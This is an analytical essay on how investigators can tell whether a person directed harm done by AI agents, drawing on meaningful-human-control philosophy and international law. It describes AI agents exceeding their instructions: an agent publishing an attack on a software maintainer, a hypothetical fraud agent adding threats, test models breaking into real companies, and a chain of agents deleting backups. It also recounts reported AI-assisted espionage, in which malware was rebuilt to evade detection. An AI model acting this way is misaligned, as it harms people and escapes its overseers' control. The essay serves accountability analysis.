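A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose its operator can call it off by radio. On one mission, the operator means to keep that option, but the enemy jams the radio ten minutes after launch. On another, the operator switches the radio off before launch so that the enemy cannot trace the signal. The records of the two missions may look almost identical, with a launch, a long silence and an explosion, but only the second operator chose in advance to give up the power to stop the weapon. A soldier who buries an ordinary mine makes the same choice, knowing that nobody can call the mine off.

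A user can lose the ability to stop an AI agent unintentionally or give it up on purpose. One user might be locked out of their account while the agent is running on a rented server. Another might start the agent on a similar server and throw away the password.

One could argue that the second user directed less of what followed, because after throwing away the password they had no more influence over it than a stranger. But one could also argue that they directed more of it, because they chose to give up the power to stop it, and hardly anyone would do that without being content with what they had started.

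The second argument is better, but only for things the user had already decided. A user who names a company, orders the theft of its records and then throws away the password is more firmly committed to that theft than one who could still change their mind. But a user who types "make money online" and throws away the password has committed only to making money. If the agent later turns to fraud, throwing away the password does not make the fraud the user's choice. It also does not excuse the user from anything they did choose, since otherwise a thief could avoid a finding of direction just by throwing away a password.

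Losing the power to stop the agent does not change the user's earlier decisions, but it does change what an investigator can conclude from the user's later silence. If the user was locked out of the account at noon and the agent began threatening customers at one o'clock, the user's failure to intervene does not suggest that they agreed with the threats.

A suspect may lie about having been locked out. The investigator can check whether they tried to get back in, or asked the hosting company or the model's provider to shut the agent down. Someone who has lost control of an agent and objects to what it is doing will usually try to stop it. However, a lack of attempts is weaker evidence when the original task was illegal, because a criminal might be afraid to contact either company.

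### A provider that can stop what it never ordered

In an army, the person who can call off an attack is usually the one who ordered it or a superior. An AI agent often depends on a provider that can stop much of an operation by closing an account, even though the provider did not order the operation and may not know about it. The nearest military equivalent is perhaps a satellite company whose link a drone needs, and nobody would call that company the drone's commander.

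The malware loop in GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation, shows that being able to stop an operation can be very different from directing it. The operation's agents rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product detected it. According to Anthropic, separate scheduled jobs renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no human involvement.

The users could presumably have ended the loop by changing its instructions, but it could run without them. Defenders normally stop malware by learning to detect it, but detection only kept this loop going. Anthropic could cut off the model, and it says it disrupted the operation. But the power to stop an operation is a poor test of who directs it. By that test, Anthropic would have a better claim to have directed the loop than a user who was asleep, even though the group had designed the loop and decided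 what it was for.

The provider also has to notice the operation in time. Attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases completed some breaches in two to three hours, but the hacktivist behind GTG-50029 worked for a month using only stolen access keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners, which made them harder to spot. Cutting off a stolen key also cuts off the customer who owns it, so a provider may want to be fairly sure before it acts.

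Even then, closing an account may stop the agent but not the harm. GTG-20006's malware was already on victims' computers, and the group had registered its own devices in victims' systems to keep its access. An ordinary program can renew a stolen token without an AI model, and Anthropic does not say which of the scheduled jobs needed Claude. The attacker in GTG-50020 automatically switched to victims' keys after stealing them, and one victim had keys from several providers. An investigator who writes that a provider "could have stopped the operation" should therefore specify which part the provider could have stopped.

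### Models that no provider can withdraw

Some models have no provider with this power. The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone can then run a copy on their own machines. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once the weights are public, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor every user, ban users or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but people with the weights can often undo it easily.

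A company that hosts an open-weight model can close a user's account, but the user can then take the same model to another host or run it themselves. The host therefore has much less power to stop them than a company that has the only copy of a model.

Open-weight models are only slightly less capable than the best closed ones. Lee and Barry (2026) found that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The research group Epoch AI published their findings on 16 October as *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In the summer, AISI had measured a gap of four to seven months for two older open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the newer figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

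If open-weight models stay about half a year behind closed ones, a provider's power to cut off a given level of hacking ability lasts only about that long. AISI's results suggest that this power has already run out for the kind of model used in GTG-1002, the September 2025 campaign. On AISI's simulated attacks on whole networks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after the campaign, at about $46 a run instead of $85. AISI's networks had no active defenders, so this does not prove that a group could repeat GTG-1002 with a downloaded model, but it probably could. In another test, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

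An investigator still has to establish which model an operation used, and when. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The agent software was open-source, but such software can also run on a closed model, so a provider may have been able to stop the attack. The date matters because access to a model can change. Axios also reported that Z.ai was limiting GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, but by mid-October Epoch AI counted it as open-weight.

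A user's choice of an open-weight model is weak evidence that they wanted to avoid being cut off, because many honest users choose these models for being cheap and keeping data private. The choice also doesn't usually take away the user's own ability to stop the model, since they can switch off the computer they run it on.

### What a failure to stop can show

Being able to stop an operation is evidence of control, since a person who can stop it can limit what happens next. It is poor evidence of who directed the operation, because a provider may be able to stop an operation without having chosen anything about it, and the person who made all the choices may have no way to stop it.

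A person's ability to stop an operation may not protect its victims, because a criminal running the operation may want the harm to continue. In several of the most serious break-ins Anthropic reported in 2026, a person directed every step and could presumably have stopped at any of them.

A user's failure to stop an agent is useful evidence if the investigator can show that the user knew what it was doing and had time to act. Anthropic could have ended its own hacking tests in April 2026, but it did not discover until July that some had reached real companies, so letting them run is not evidence of what it wanted. If a user reads at two o'clock that the agent has copied a tenth of a company's records, has a working stop button, and goes out for the afternoon, that is good evidence that they accepted the rest of the copying, but much weaker evidence that they had ordered the break-in that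 morning.

An actual intervention is even better evidence. If the user stops the agent when it targets a hospital but lets it continue against a law firm, they have made a choice about both targets. If they shut everything down when they discover a fraud, that suggests they hadn't wanted it, unless they had just learned that the police were looking for them and might have stopped for that reason.

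## Checking whether the operation followed a person's reasons and traces back to someone

Besides checking what a user instructed, approved or interrupted at particular moments, an investigator can also ask whether the agent would have acted differently over the whole operation if the user had wanted something else. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account of control on this relationship between what a system does and what people want. It sets two necessary conditions. *Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. *Tracing* means that what the system does leads back to at least one person who understood it and could answer for it.

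### Guidance control

The account builds on a theory of human action published in 1998 by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that people are morally responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. This requires the process behind the action to be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that it would lead the person to recognise strong reasons and act on them in a wide enough range of situations. The process must also be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may know they ought to go out and help a stranger in the street but be unable to, so their process isn't responsive enough. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well but fails the second condition, because the reasons are somebody else's.

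Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for what they do even if earlier causes fully explain it. For a compatibilist, a machine can be part of the process through which a person acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to weapons, treating a weapon as part of the commander's way of deciding and acting. Some opponents of compatibilism think responsibility depends on a special human power to escape earlier causes. If they were right, handing a decision to a machine might immediately end human responsibility for it, since the machine has no such power.

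A person can be responsible for the outcome of a process they can't predict. In one of the paper's examples, someone settles an important matter by tossing a coin and has to answer for the result because they chose to rely on the coin. A user who leaves a choice to an erratic agent is in a similar position. But the person who tossed the coin didn't choose how it landed, and whether a user directs an agent's operation depends on what the user chose.

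### Tracking a person's reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to define responsiveness more exactly. Nozick held that a true belief is knowledge only if it follows the facts, meaning the person would not have believed it if it were false. One of their examples is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only by detecting snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

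A weapon has to track both the facts and the commander's reasons. Suppose a commander orders a strike on a building but would call it off if children were inside. The weapon must correctly detect whether children are there. If they are, it must hold its fire, because their presence changes what the commander has reason to do.

Tracking helps an investigator distinguish an operation that a person directed from one that matched the person's wishes by chance. Suppose a user with a grudge against a rival shop tells an agent to make money online, and the agent happens to rob that shop. The user had a motive and is delighted. But the robbery didn't track the user's wishes, because the agent picked the shop for its weak security and would have robbed it even if the user's family had owned it.

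Tracking is hard to check from a log because it depends on what the agent would have done if the person's reasons had been different, and a log records only what it did. The best evidence is often a user's change of mind. If a user asks for customers' addresses on Monday and their card numbers on Tuesday, and the agent switches when told to, the operation is following the user. If the user never changed their mind, the investigator can rerun the agent with different instructions. No agent will follow every correction, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only a reasonable level of reliability for the purpose, but don't specify that level.

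In the retailer case, the theft passes this test, since a user who wanted supplier invoices instead would have asked for those and presumably got them. The wiping of the backup server fails it if the instructions never mentioned the backups, because a user who privately wanted them to survive would have lost them anyway.

An operation can follow a user's reasons even if the user hides them from the agent. GTG-1002's users lied to Claude about the purpose of their espionage, but if they had wanted different files, they would have given different orders, and Claude would probably have followed them.

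An investigator should use tracking to support a finding of direction only if the user's reasons reached the agent through something the user decided, such as an instruction, an approval or a setting. Suppose an agent reads its user's messages, notices complaints about a former landlord and sends the landlord threats without being asked. The agent tracks the user's feelings closely, because it would have threatened somebody else if the user had complained about somebody else. But the user decided nothing, so this tracking doesn't show that the user directed the threats.

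### Control without a hand on the controls

On this view, a commander can still control a weapon long after launch and from far away, but the weapon's behaviour must respond to human reasons "no matter how many system levels, models, software, or devices" come in between. Being close to the machine does not guarantee control, because a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter morally.

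Devitt imagines an arrow with stabilisers that return it to its programmed path, and considers its flight consistent with human intent but not under human control. Under the tracking condition, however, the stabilisers improve the archer's control, because the arrow goes where the archer wanted despite the wind. The tracking view is more useful for judging whether a person directed the operation, since the archer chose the target with or without stabilisers.

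Peter Asaro wants a person to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack by an autonomous weapon, while Roorda argues that NATO's targeting procedures can provide enough control before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, but doubt that current procedures are adequate. The commander would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the risk of enemy tampering and the operators' training, among other things. Commanders may not understand all this even if they are required to.

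More automation can increase control, according to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*. They discuss a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the driver died. Tesla argued that he had not been monitoring the car properly. He had control in a limited sense, because the car would have slowed if he had braked. But the car could not act on his wish to arrive safely. It did not detect the lorry or respond to his inattention by slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane. A car that did both would have tracked his reasons better while leaving him less to do.

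### From immediate intentions to distant values

A driver has many reasons, so Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange them by how closely they influence what the car does. The intention to steer right is closest, the plan to drive home is further away, and traffic laws and a society's values are further still. Distant reasons are usually more complex than close ones and take effect through them. One turn of the wheel may serve the driver's intentions to leave the motorway, get home, sleep well and do a good day's work the next day.

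Users of AI agents often supply only the more distant reasons, like train passengers who choose where to go but not how fast. An investigator should therefore identify the most specific of the user's reasons that the operation followed. That reason is a plan to steal from a particular company if the user asked for its customer records, but only the wish for money if the user asked just to "make money online".

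Near and distant reasons can also conflict. As an illustration, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest a rule that a car follows a near reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. In their story, John is driving home late and comes across a crash. He knows he has a duty to stop and help, but he doesn't feel like it and accelerates. The car disconnects his pedals and steering wheel, pulls over, and tells him to put on his safety vest and get out.

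This rule favours safety and social norms over the driver's freedom, though a different rule could do the opposite. Which reasons a system should follow "remains a normative question" on which reasonable people may disagree. An AI agent that refuses its user's request closely resembles John's car.

### Four properties for designers

Engineers cannot build directly from a phrase such as "responsive to reasons". *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) therefore derives four properties from tracking and tracing, and applies them to automated driving and to software that assesses job applicants. The last column of the table adapts each property to an investigation.

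| Property | In an automated car | What an investigator can ask |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit domain in which the system can and ought to operate | Engineers specify the roads and conditions it can handle, and moral aims such as avoiding accidents | Did anyone set limits, and did the agent stay within them? |
| Compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities | The driver and the car do not each assume that the other is driving | Did the user and the agent interpret the task in the same way? |
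| Ability and authority that match responsibility | The driver has working controls and enough warning to use them | Could this person have changed the result? |
| Explicit links between the system's actions and human decisions | Records connect what the car did to choices by its designers and driver | Does the harm lead back to a decision, and whose? |

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. They treat each as a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. At Delft, Suryana (2026) continues the work on cars in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, which also tries to turn the theory into something engineers can use.

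The third property contains a rule that looks like a test for blame. A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A driver whom the car alerts at the last second has the authority to take over but not the ability, so holding that driver fully responsible for the crash would be unfair. Limiting responsibility when someone lacks the ability to act is a sensible way to avoid creating moral crumple zones, but it works badly for misuse. A beginner who orders an agent to attack a hospital may have complete authority over the agent and almost no ability to hack, and that lack of ability should not excuse them. The rule is about dividing tasks fairly when building a system, and the beginner has no grounds to complain of unfairness.

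The links between actions and decisions are more useful. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want them to work in both directions. A person making a decision should realise that they are responsible for its effects, and anybody starting from a harmful effect should be able to find the decisions behind it. Investigators work in the second direction. Carmakers can keep records that make this easier, but criminals have good reason to obstruct it.

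### An agent that obeys a fraudster

The account is hard to apply to the fraudster who wants an agent to target lonely people over 70. An agent that obeys tracks the fraudster's reasons but goes against those of the victims, the provider and nearly everyone else. An agent that refuses does the reverse. Both respond to human reasons, so we have to decide whose reasons count before we can say which agent is under human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to the human moral reasons "relevant in the circumstances", and acknowledge that people may disagree about which those are.

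If the investigator used the rule for John's car, society's norms would override the fraudster's plan, and the obedient agent would fail the tracking condition. That rule may be good for designing agents, but it would be absurd in a fraud investigation, because the more faithfully the agent carried out the fraud, the more easily the fraudster could argue that it was out of control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to gain an advantage. They conclude that the weapon meets both conditions, since it responds to what the commander wants, however wrong that is, and the commander understands what they are doing. Meaningful human control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be good. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly accept that control does not stop people from deliberately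 using a system unethically. All of them would probably reply that the fraudster controls the obedient agent.

This is the right result for an investigator, but it makes the standard less moral than it sounds. Elsewhere in the same paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect current weapons to fail the tracking condition because these weapons cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires. So the same weapon can fail under a commander who cares about the law and pass under one who doesn't. That is consistent if tracking always concerns a particular person's reasons. But establishing meaningful control then identifies only whose wishes the weapon served, not whether it should have served them.

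Veluwenkamp (2022), another Delft philosopher, thinks the account confuses two kinds of reason. A *motivating* reason is what moves somebody to act, while a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. That belief motivates her, but if it stays dry, rain was never a normative reason to take the umbrella. Later work on tracking, including that of Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, mostly describes intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that tracking should concern normative reasons, because guidance control does. A drug addict has motives for taking the drug but lacks control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

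If that is correct, the fraudster's agent is probably not under meaningful human control, since it ignores the strong moral reasons against defrauding anyone. But this doesn't answer the investigator's question, because the fraudster got what they asked for.

Veluwenkamp also points out that many moral theories treat normative reasons as the same for everyone. Then a reason for a car's driver is equally a reason for its designer, so we cannot tell which of them was in control by checking whether the car responded to it. Veluwenkamp would therefore use only tracing to assign responsibility. The account could instead track motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but it would then lose the support it gets from theories of moral responsibility. An investigator can track motivating reasons without that support, because a finding that someone directed the operation does not have to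 justify blame.

Direction and meaningful human control therefore need separate findings. Direction is a matter of fact, whereas Veluwenkamp treats meaningful human control as a moral standard for whether a system responds to the reasons it should. A fraudster can direct an operation that fails this standard completely. Once the two findings are separated, tracking carries over well from weapons to AI agents, and it works for harmful aims as well as good ones.

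The refusing agent also becomes easier to describe. Suppose it agrees to write love letters to the victims but refuses to threaten those who stop paying. The user directed the letters. The provider's training probably explains why there were no threats, but that does not mean the provider directed the rest of the fraud, since nobody there chose these victims or wanted their money.

### Tracing an outcome to a person

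Tracing means that a person may be responsible for something now because of a choice they made earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to respond to reasons when the crash happens, but they chose to drink knowing that they would drive, so responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice. Responsibility would not trace back to the driver if somebody had secretly drugged their tea.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to cases with several people. A pilot has to check before a flight that the aircraft will allow them to do their job, including avoiding a collision, but they also rely on engineers and mechanics. If the pilot could not have discovered a fault, responsibility may trace back to the people who should have prevented it. For tracing to succeed, at least one person among those who design or use the system must meet two requirements:

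1. They understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, or are in a position to understand this.
2. They understand that others may justifiably blame them for those effects, or are in a position to understand this.

The same person has to meet both conditions. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody both understands the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio see a similar danger when a carmaker knows a system's limits and shifts responsibility to drivers through its terms and conditions. An AI provider's terms of use could shift responsibility to users in the same way.

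**A user without technical understanding** may still meet both requirements for the harm they asked for. The fraudster who targets lonely people can understand that the victims will lose money and that others will blame whoever arranged it, without knowing how a language model works. Tracing a side effect such as the lost backups to the user is harder, because it depends partly on what they could foresee. The drunk driver example applies to some of these users, because a person who deliberately avoids learning what an agent does may be responsible for their ignorance. That would support blaming them for the deletion, but not concluding that they decided on it.

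The developer's staff often understand a model's capabilities better than any user, and they know that people may blame them for harm. Because the account allows the responsible person to be anywhere in the system's design history, an investigator could trace almost any misuse to the developer. Such a trace may justify examining how the developer tested the model, but it is nearly useless for deciding who directed a particular operation, because every trace would end with the same engineers.

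Anthropic's hacking tests show that an operation can trace back to someone who didn't direct it. No person chose the companies that the models attacked, but the break-ins trace back at least partly to Anthropic's failure to check whether the test environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic was in much the same position as the pilot, because it could have checked this beforehand.

**A chain of agents** makes tracking and tracing harder. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to a decision that it is unclear who is responsible, and a "problem of many things", where several technologies also influence one another. Suppose a user tells a lead agent to get a retailer's customer records. The lead agent tells a second agent to make room for them on a server, and the second tells a third to delete old files. The third agent deletes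 the backups. Each instruction is a reasonable way to carry out the one before, but the user never considered the deletion.

An investigator has to compare each instruction with the one before it to find where the destructive step first appeared. Here, it was probably in the order to delete old files. The trace then has to continue past the agent that gave the order to whoever set up the chain, because on this account only a person can be responsible. That person may have known that the agents could delete files, or may have understood very little about how they worked.

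Small errors can accumulate. If each handover preserves the user's aim 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all five handovers in a chain preserve it about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Both assumptions are invented, and real errors may be less independent because the agents often run on the same model. A later agent might also correct an earlier mistake. But a long chain does not by itself mean that the user no longer directed the operation. If the last agent stole the records that the user asked for, the user directed the theft, however many agents were involved.

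The chain may also cross from one user to another. Suppose the lead agent hires a stranger's agent, which then breaks into the retailer. The reasons for the break-in lead back to the first user, but the stranger may be the only person who understands that agent and can turn it off. The first user directed the break-in if they had asked for one. The stranger directed it only if they knew what their agent had agreed to do and let it continue.

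Tracing is weakest when nobody had both understanding and authority. MJ Rathbun's user had the authority to change or stop the agent but apparently knew little about what it was doing. The companies behind its models presumably understood the models better, but they had not set the agent to work. The user was arguably "in a position to understand", since they could have read the agent's posts. That is a fair reason to blame them, but if an investigator accepted it as proof of direction, every user who could have paid more attention would count as directing whatever their agent did. Tracing therefore applies only partly to AI agents, as a way to look for people who may be responsible.

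### Accountability without a chain of command

An autonomous weapon's operation can usually be traced to a person because armies appoint commanders in advance. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS would require states to ensure individual accountability, in part by operating the weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". States would also need effective internal procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that might violate IHL. To promote accountability, they should provide interfaces that people can understand, written guidance, and training in the weapon's capabilities and limits.

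The campaign group Stop Killer Robots insists in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in Geneva in March, that chains of command "will and must always be human". The group also argues that accountability is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

An army can usually find out who was on duty, who gave the order and what training they had, even when many people shared control. When a civilian misuses an AI agent, an investigator may have only a false name, a stolen access key or an account that several people shared. A criminal gang may have a leader, but it is unlikely to keep records of rank or investigate its own incidents. The AI provider can investigate some of what happened, but it did not appoint the user and may never learn who they were.

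Veluwenkamp separates the question of whether anyone is responsible for a harm from the question of whether we know who it is. In an army, the second question is often easier, because somebody's position is on record even if their control is in doubt. In an operation such as GTG-1002, investigators may find strong evidence in the records that people chose the targets and approved the thefts, but not which members of the group did so. They can therefore establish that a person directed an operation before identifying who it was.

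The reverse mistake is to assume that someone controlled an operation because their name is linked to it, as when an attacker uses a customer's stolen access key. The customer may have stored the key carelessly, and might reasonably have to answer for that, but their reasons had no influence on the attack.

How important it is to identify the person depends on how the finding will be used. A provider whose logs show that somebody chose each victim and changed the ransom demands can block that activity without knowing the person's name. A prosecutor needs evidence that connects those decisions to the defendant, such as a device, a payment or a witness. Without it, the prosecutor may be able to prove only that somebody directed the operation.

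## Weighing the checks together to reach a finding

The checks usually give conflicting results, so an assessor has to decide which facts matter most before concluding that somebody directed an operation. In the retailer case, the user chose the victim and the records but said "yes" to wiping the backups without reading the request, and may have had time to stop the agent.

The assessment goes best in a fixed order. The assessor first settles the unit of assessment, normally a single victim, and then asks what limits the user set, what the user knew, which approvals were real decisions, whether anyone could have stopped the agent, and whose reasons the operation followed. Article 36 expects an investigation into a weapon's bad outcome to start from the moment a person chose to activate it, even if the cause was a malfunction or bad information. For an agent, that moment is the first instruction.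 An assessor who starts from the harm instead will be tempted to read the instruction as a request for the harm.

### Three ways to combine the checks

One rule is to find that a person directs the operation only if it passes every check. Article 36's position on weapons is close to this. It says the elements of control add up "cumulatively", but that each also has its own test of sufficiency. Control as a whole is sufficient only if the use of the weapon passes all of these tests, so a commander's perfect understanding of the weapon can't make up for knowing nothing about the village below it. In its 2017 paper, Article 36 called these "subsidiary tests" and did not expect them to produce a single hard boundary.

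Requiring a pass on every check suits commanders, who have a duty on every point, and it protects suspects from a finding based on one ambiguous fact. But it would clear most users who really did direct an operation. Suppose these users pass each of five independent checks 80% of the time. Only 33% of them would pass all five (0.8⁵). The figures are invented, and real checks overlap, which would raise that share, but a user could also fail a check deliberately, for example by throwing away the password.

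Adding up points avoids this. Guru and colleagues also add components in the risk score for their study of 832 banned accounts. Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. In one of the study's examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplying would give a risk of zero because the user has no bad intent, although the exploit is plainly dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

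A points total for direction would have a worse problem, because it could rank two cases in the wrong order. Suppose each of the five checks earns 0 to 2 points. A thief names a company and orders an agent to steal its records, but understands nothing about hacking, reads none of the approval requests and throws away the password. The thief gets 2 points for limits and 2 for reasons, or 4 out of 10. A careful tester sets narrow limits, knows the agent well, reads every request and has a working stop button, but the agent attacks an unrelated company. The tester gets 8 points, more than the thief, even though the thief directed the theft and the tester did not direct the attack.

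Different weights could correct this, but the thief scores higher only if the check on reasons outweighs the checks on knowledge, approvals and stopping combined. The result then depends on that one check, and adding the others makes little difference.

It is better to let a few facts decide, and to look for them in this order:

1. Did a person's instruction, edit or considered approval select this victim, or this kind of victim, and this kind of harm? If so, the person directed it, however little they knew about the method and whether or not they could have stopped it.
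2. If not, did a person learn what the agent was doing while they could still stop it, and let it continue? If so, they accepted what came afterwards, but they did not direct what had already happened.
3. If the answer to both questions is no, nobody directed the act, even if the user should have seen it coming.

This partly keeps Article 36's thresholds, because a finding that a person directs the agent requires at least one real decision by that person, however strong the other evidence is.

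The weakness of this method is that the deciding fact may be missing, especially if the user deleted the instruction. Adding up the evidence is then useful for working out whether the instruction existed. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% chance that the user ordered an extortion, then finds three independent signs, each three times as likely to appear if the user ordered it as if they didn't. Together the signs are 27 times as likely, which raises the chance from 10% to 75%. If all three come from a summary that the agent wrote, they aren't independent, and the rise should be much smaller.

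### Direction and initiative as separate scales

The assessor should record the result on two scales, one for human direction and one for agent initiative, because both can be high at once. This happens, for example, if a person picks a ministry and orders the theft of its mail, and an agent works out every step by itself. A single scale from human to machine suits labour rather than decisions, because a larger share of the work for one leaves less for the other. The estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work in GTG-1002, for instance, leaves only 10 to 20% for people.

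Three levels on each scale are probably as many as the evidence will support:

| Level | Human direction | Agent initiative |
|---|---|---|
| High | A person chose this particular thing, or considered it and approved it | The agent worked out what to do next, or whom to do it to |
| Medium | It fell within what a person had asked for, or a person knowingly let it continue | The agent chose how to carry out a step that a person had set |
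| Low | No person's decision covered it | The agent followed detailed steps, or did nothing |

The record should also note any departure from the instructions, because initiative alone isn't a fault. An agent shows initiative both when it works out for itself how to get into the network its user named and when it breaks into a different one, but only the second suggests that the model does things nobody asked for.

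Each stage of the operation needs its own entry, because an average over the whole operation would hide where people made decisions. Anthropic describes the AI's autonomy in GTG-1002 as increasing through the attack, with people still involved at a few decision points.

### Three cases worked to a finding

The three cases below are GTG-1002, MJ Rathbun and an invented fraud. In the fraud, a user gives an agent a single instruction to find people who have lost money in investment scams, pose as a recovery service, and charge them $200 in advance to get the money back. The agent runs for 12 days and sends 40,000 messages, and 260 people pay.

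The user checks in three times, for 25 minutes in total. On day 3 they read a summary and change nothing. On day 7 they raise the fee to $350. The next day, the agent starts threatening to report people to the tax authorities unless they pay. On day 10 the user reads about the threats, asks how much money they have brought in, and leaves the agent running.

| Case and stage | Main evidence | Human direction | Agent initiative |
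|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002: choosing a target | People entered it | High | Low |
| GTG-1002: mapping its systems | The order to attack implied it | Medium | High |
| GTG-1002: breaking in | A person reviewed the findings for 2 to 10 minutes and approved | High | High |
| GTG-1002: taking data | A person approved the final list after the agent had downloaded the data | High for the final list, medium for the rest | High |
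| Fraud: the 260 payments | The instruction set the lie and the kind of victim | High for the fraud, medium for the choice of individuals | High |
| Fraud: the higher fee | The user changed the sum | High | Low |
| Fraud: threats before the day 10 check-in | Nobody asked for them or knew about them | Low | High, a departure |
| Fraud: threats after it | The user knew and let them continue | Medium | High |
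| MJ Rathbun: offering code to Matplotlib | The user told the agent to find projects and fix bugs | Medium | High |
| MJ Rathbun: the attack on Shambaugh | No known order or approval | Probably low | High, probably a departure |
| MJ Rathbun: leaving the attack online | The user kept the agent running for six days | Medium at most | Low |

In GTG-1002, the approvals and the instructions conflict slightly. The agent tested its code against a target before anybody approved the break-in, so people can't have directed the test through that approval. The instruction should take precedence, because somebody had entered that target for the agent to attack. For an organisation the group broke into, the finding is that people directed the attack and the agent worked out nearly all of the method. If the users had switched off every approval point, the entry for the break-in would drop from high to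 medium, but the overall finding would be the same. Confidence should be higher about the campaign as a whole than about any one target, because Anthropic published its conclusions without the logs.

The user directed the fraud by choosing the lie and the kind of victim in their one instruction. This holds even though they spent only 25 minutes on it, about 0.14% of the 12 days, and the agent sent 10,000 messages for each time they started it or checked on it.

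The threats are harder to judge. Someone with experience of this sort of fraud might have expected them, and the user could have stopped the agent at any time, so the checks on knowledge and stopping both count against the user from day 8. But the agent departed from the instruction, and that should outweigh both checks until day 10, when the user learned about the threats. A court might hold the user responsible for the earlier threats too, but the provider needs to know that its model started making them without being asked.

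MJ Rathbun's attack is the least certain of the three cases. The agent's personality file had instructions to push back and not to stand down. But according to the copy in Shambaugh's follow-up post, the file also included "Don't be an asshole" under the heading "The Only Real Rule". The attack arguably broke that rule, so the file supports finding either that the attack was within the instructions or that it departed from them.

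Shambaugh gives a 75% probability that the agent acted unprompted. He splits that 75% between the user having written the combative lines and the agent having added them itself. Instructions in the default file of OpenClaw, the software the agent ran on, invite the agent to make such additions. Who wrote the lines matters for blame, but in neither case did a person decide to attack anyone, so the user did not direct the attack, even if they should have foreseen it. A person made that decision only in the scenario to which Shambaugh gives the remaining 25%.

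### Tests for states that act through proxies

International law already has tests for deciding whether a state directed harm caused by a private group, such as a rebel army or a gang of hackers. Because these tests start from a past event, they are closer to an investigator's task than the weapons standard is.

The strictest test is *effective control*, from the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment about the contras. In Duško Tadić's appeal, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read that judgment as requiring a state to give private individuals specific instructions about the unlawful acts, in addition to financing and supervising them (ICTY, 1999). The contras did not meet this test, but some agents whom the United States paid and supervised in Nicaragua did, because they had such instructions.

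The tribunal thought this was too strict for organised groups and required only *overall control*. According to ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic*, the state must go beyond financing and equipping the group and help plan and supervise its operations, but it need not order individual actions. The tribunal reasoned that members of an organised group normally follow its rules and leaders. It also wanted to stop states from escaping responsibility by using private individuals for work that their own officials could not or should not do. For a lone individual or an unorganised group, it still required specific instructions or public approval afterwards.

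Article 8 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001) uses different wording. A private group's conduct counts as the state's if the group acted "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state in carrying it out. Any one of the three is enough, and Mačák, who applies the article to cyber operations, argues that each is a separate standard. The International Court of Justice kept the effective control test in a 2007 case about the genocide at Srebrenica.

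The overall control test is too broad for AI agents, although it seems to fit them. A user equips the agent, gives it a plan and can usually supervise it, and a lead agent with several others under it looks a little like an organised group. Nearly every user would therefore meet the test, and would then count as directing the loss of the backups and every other departure.

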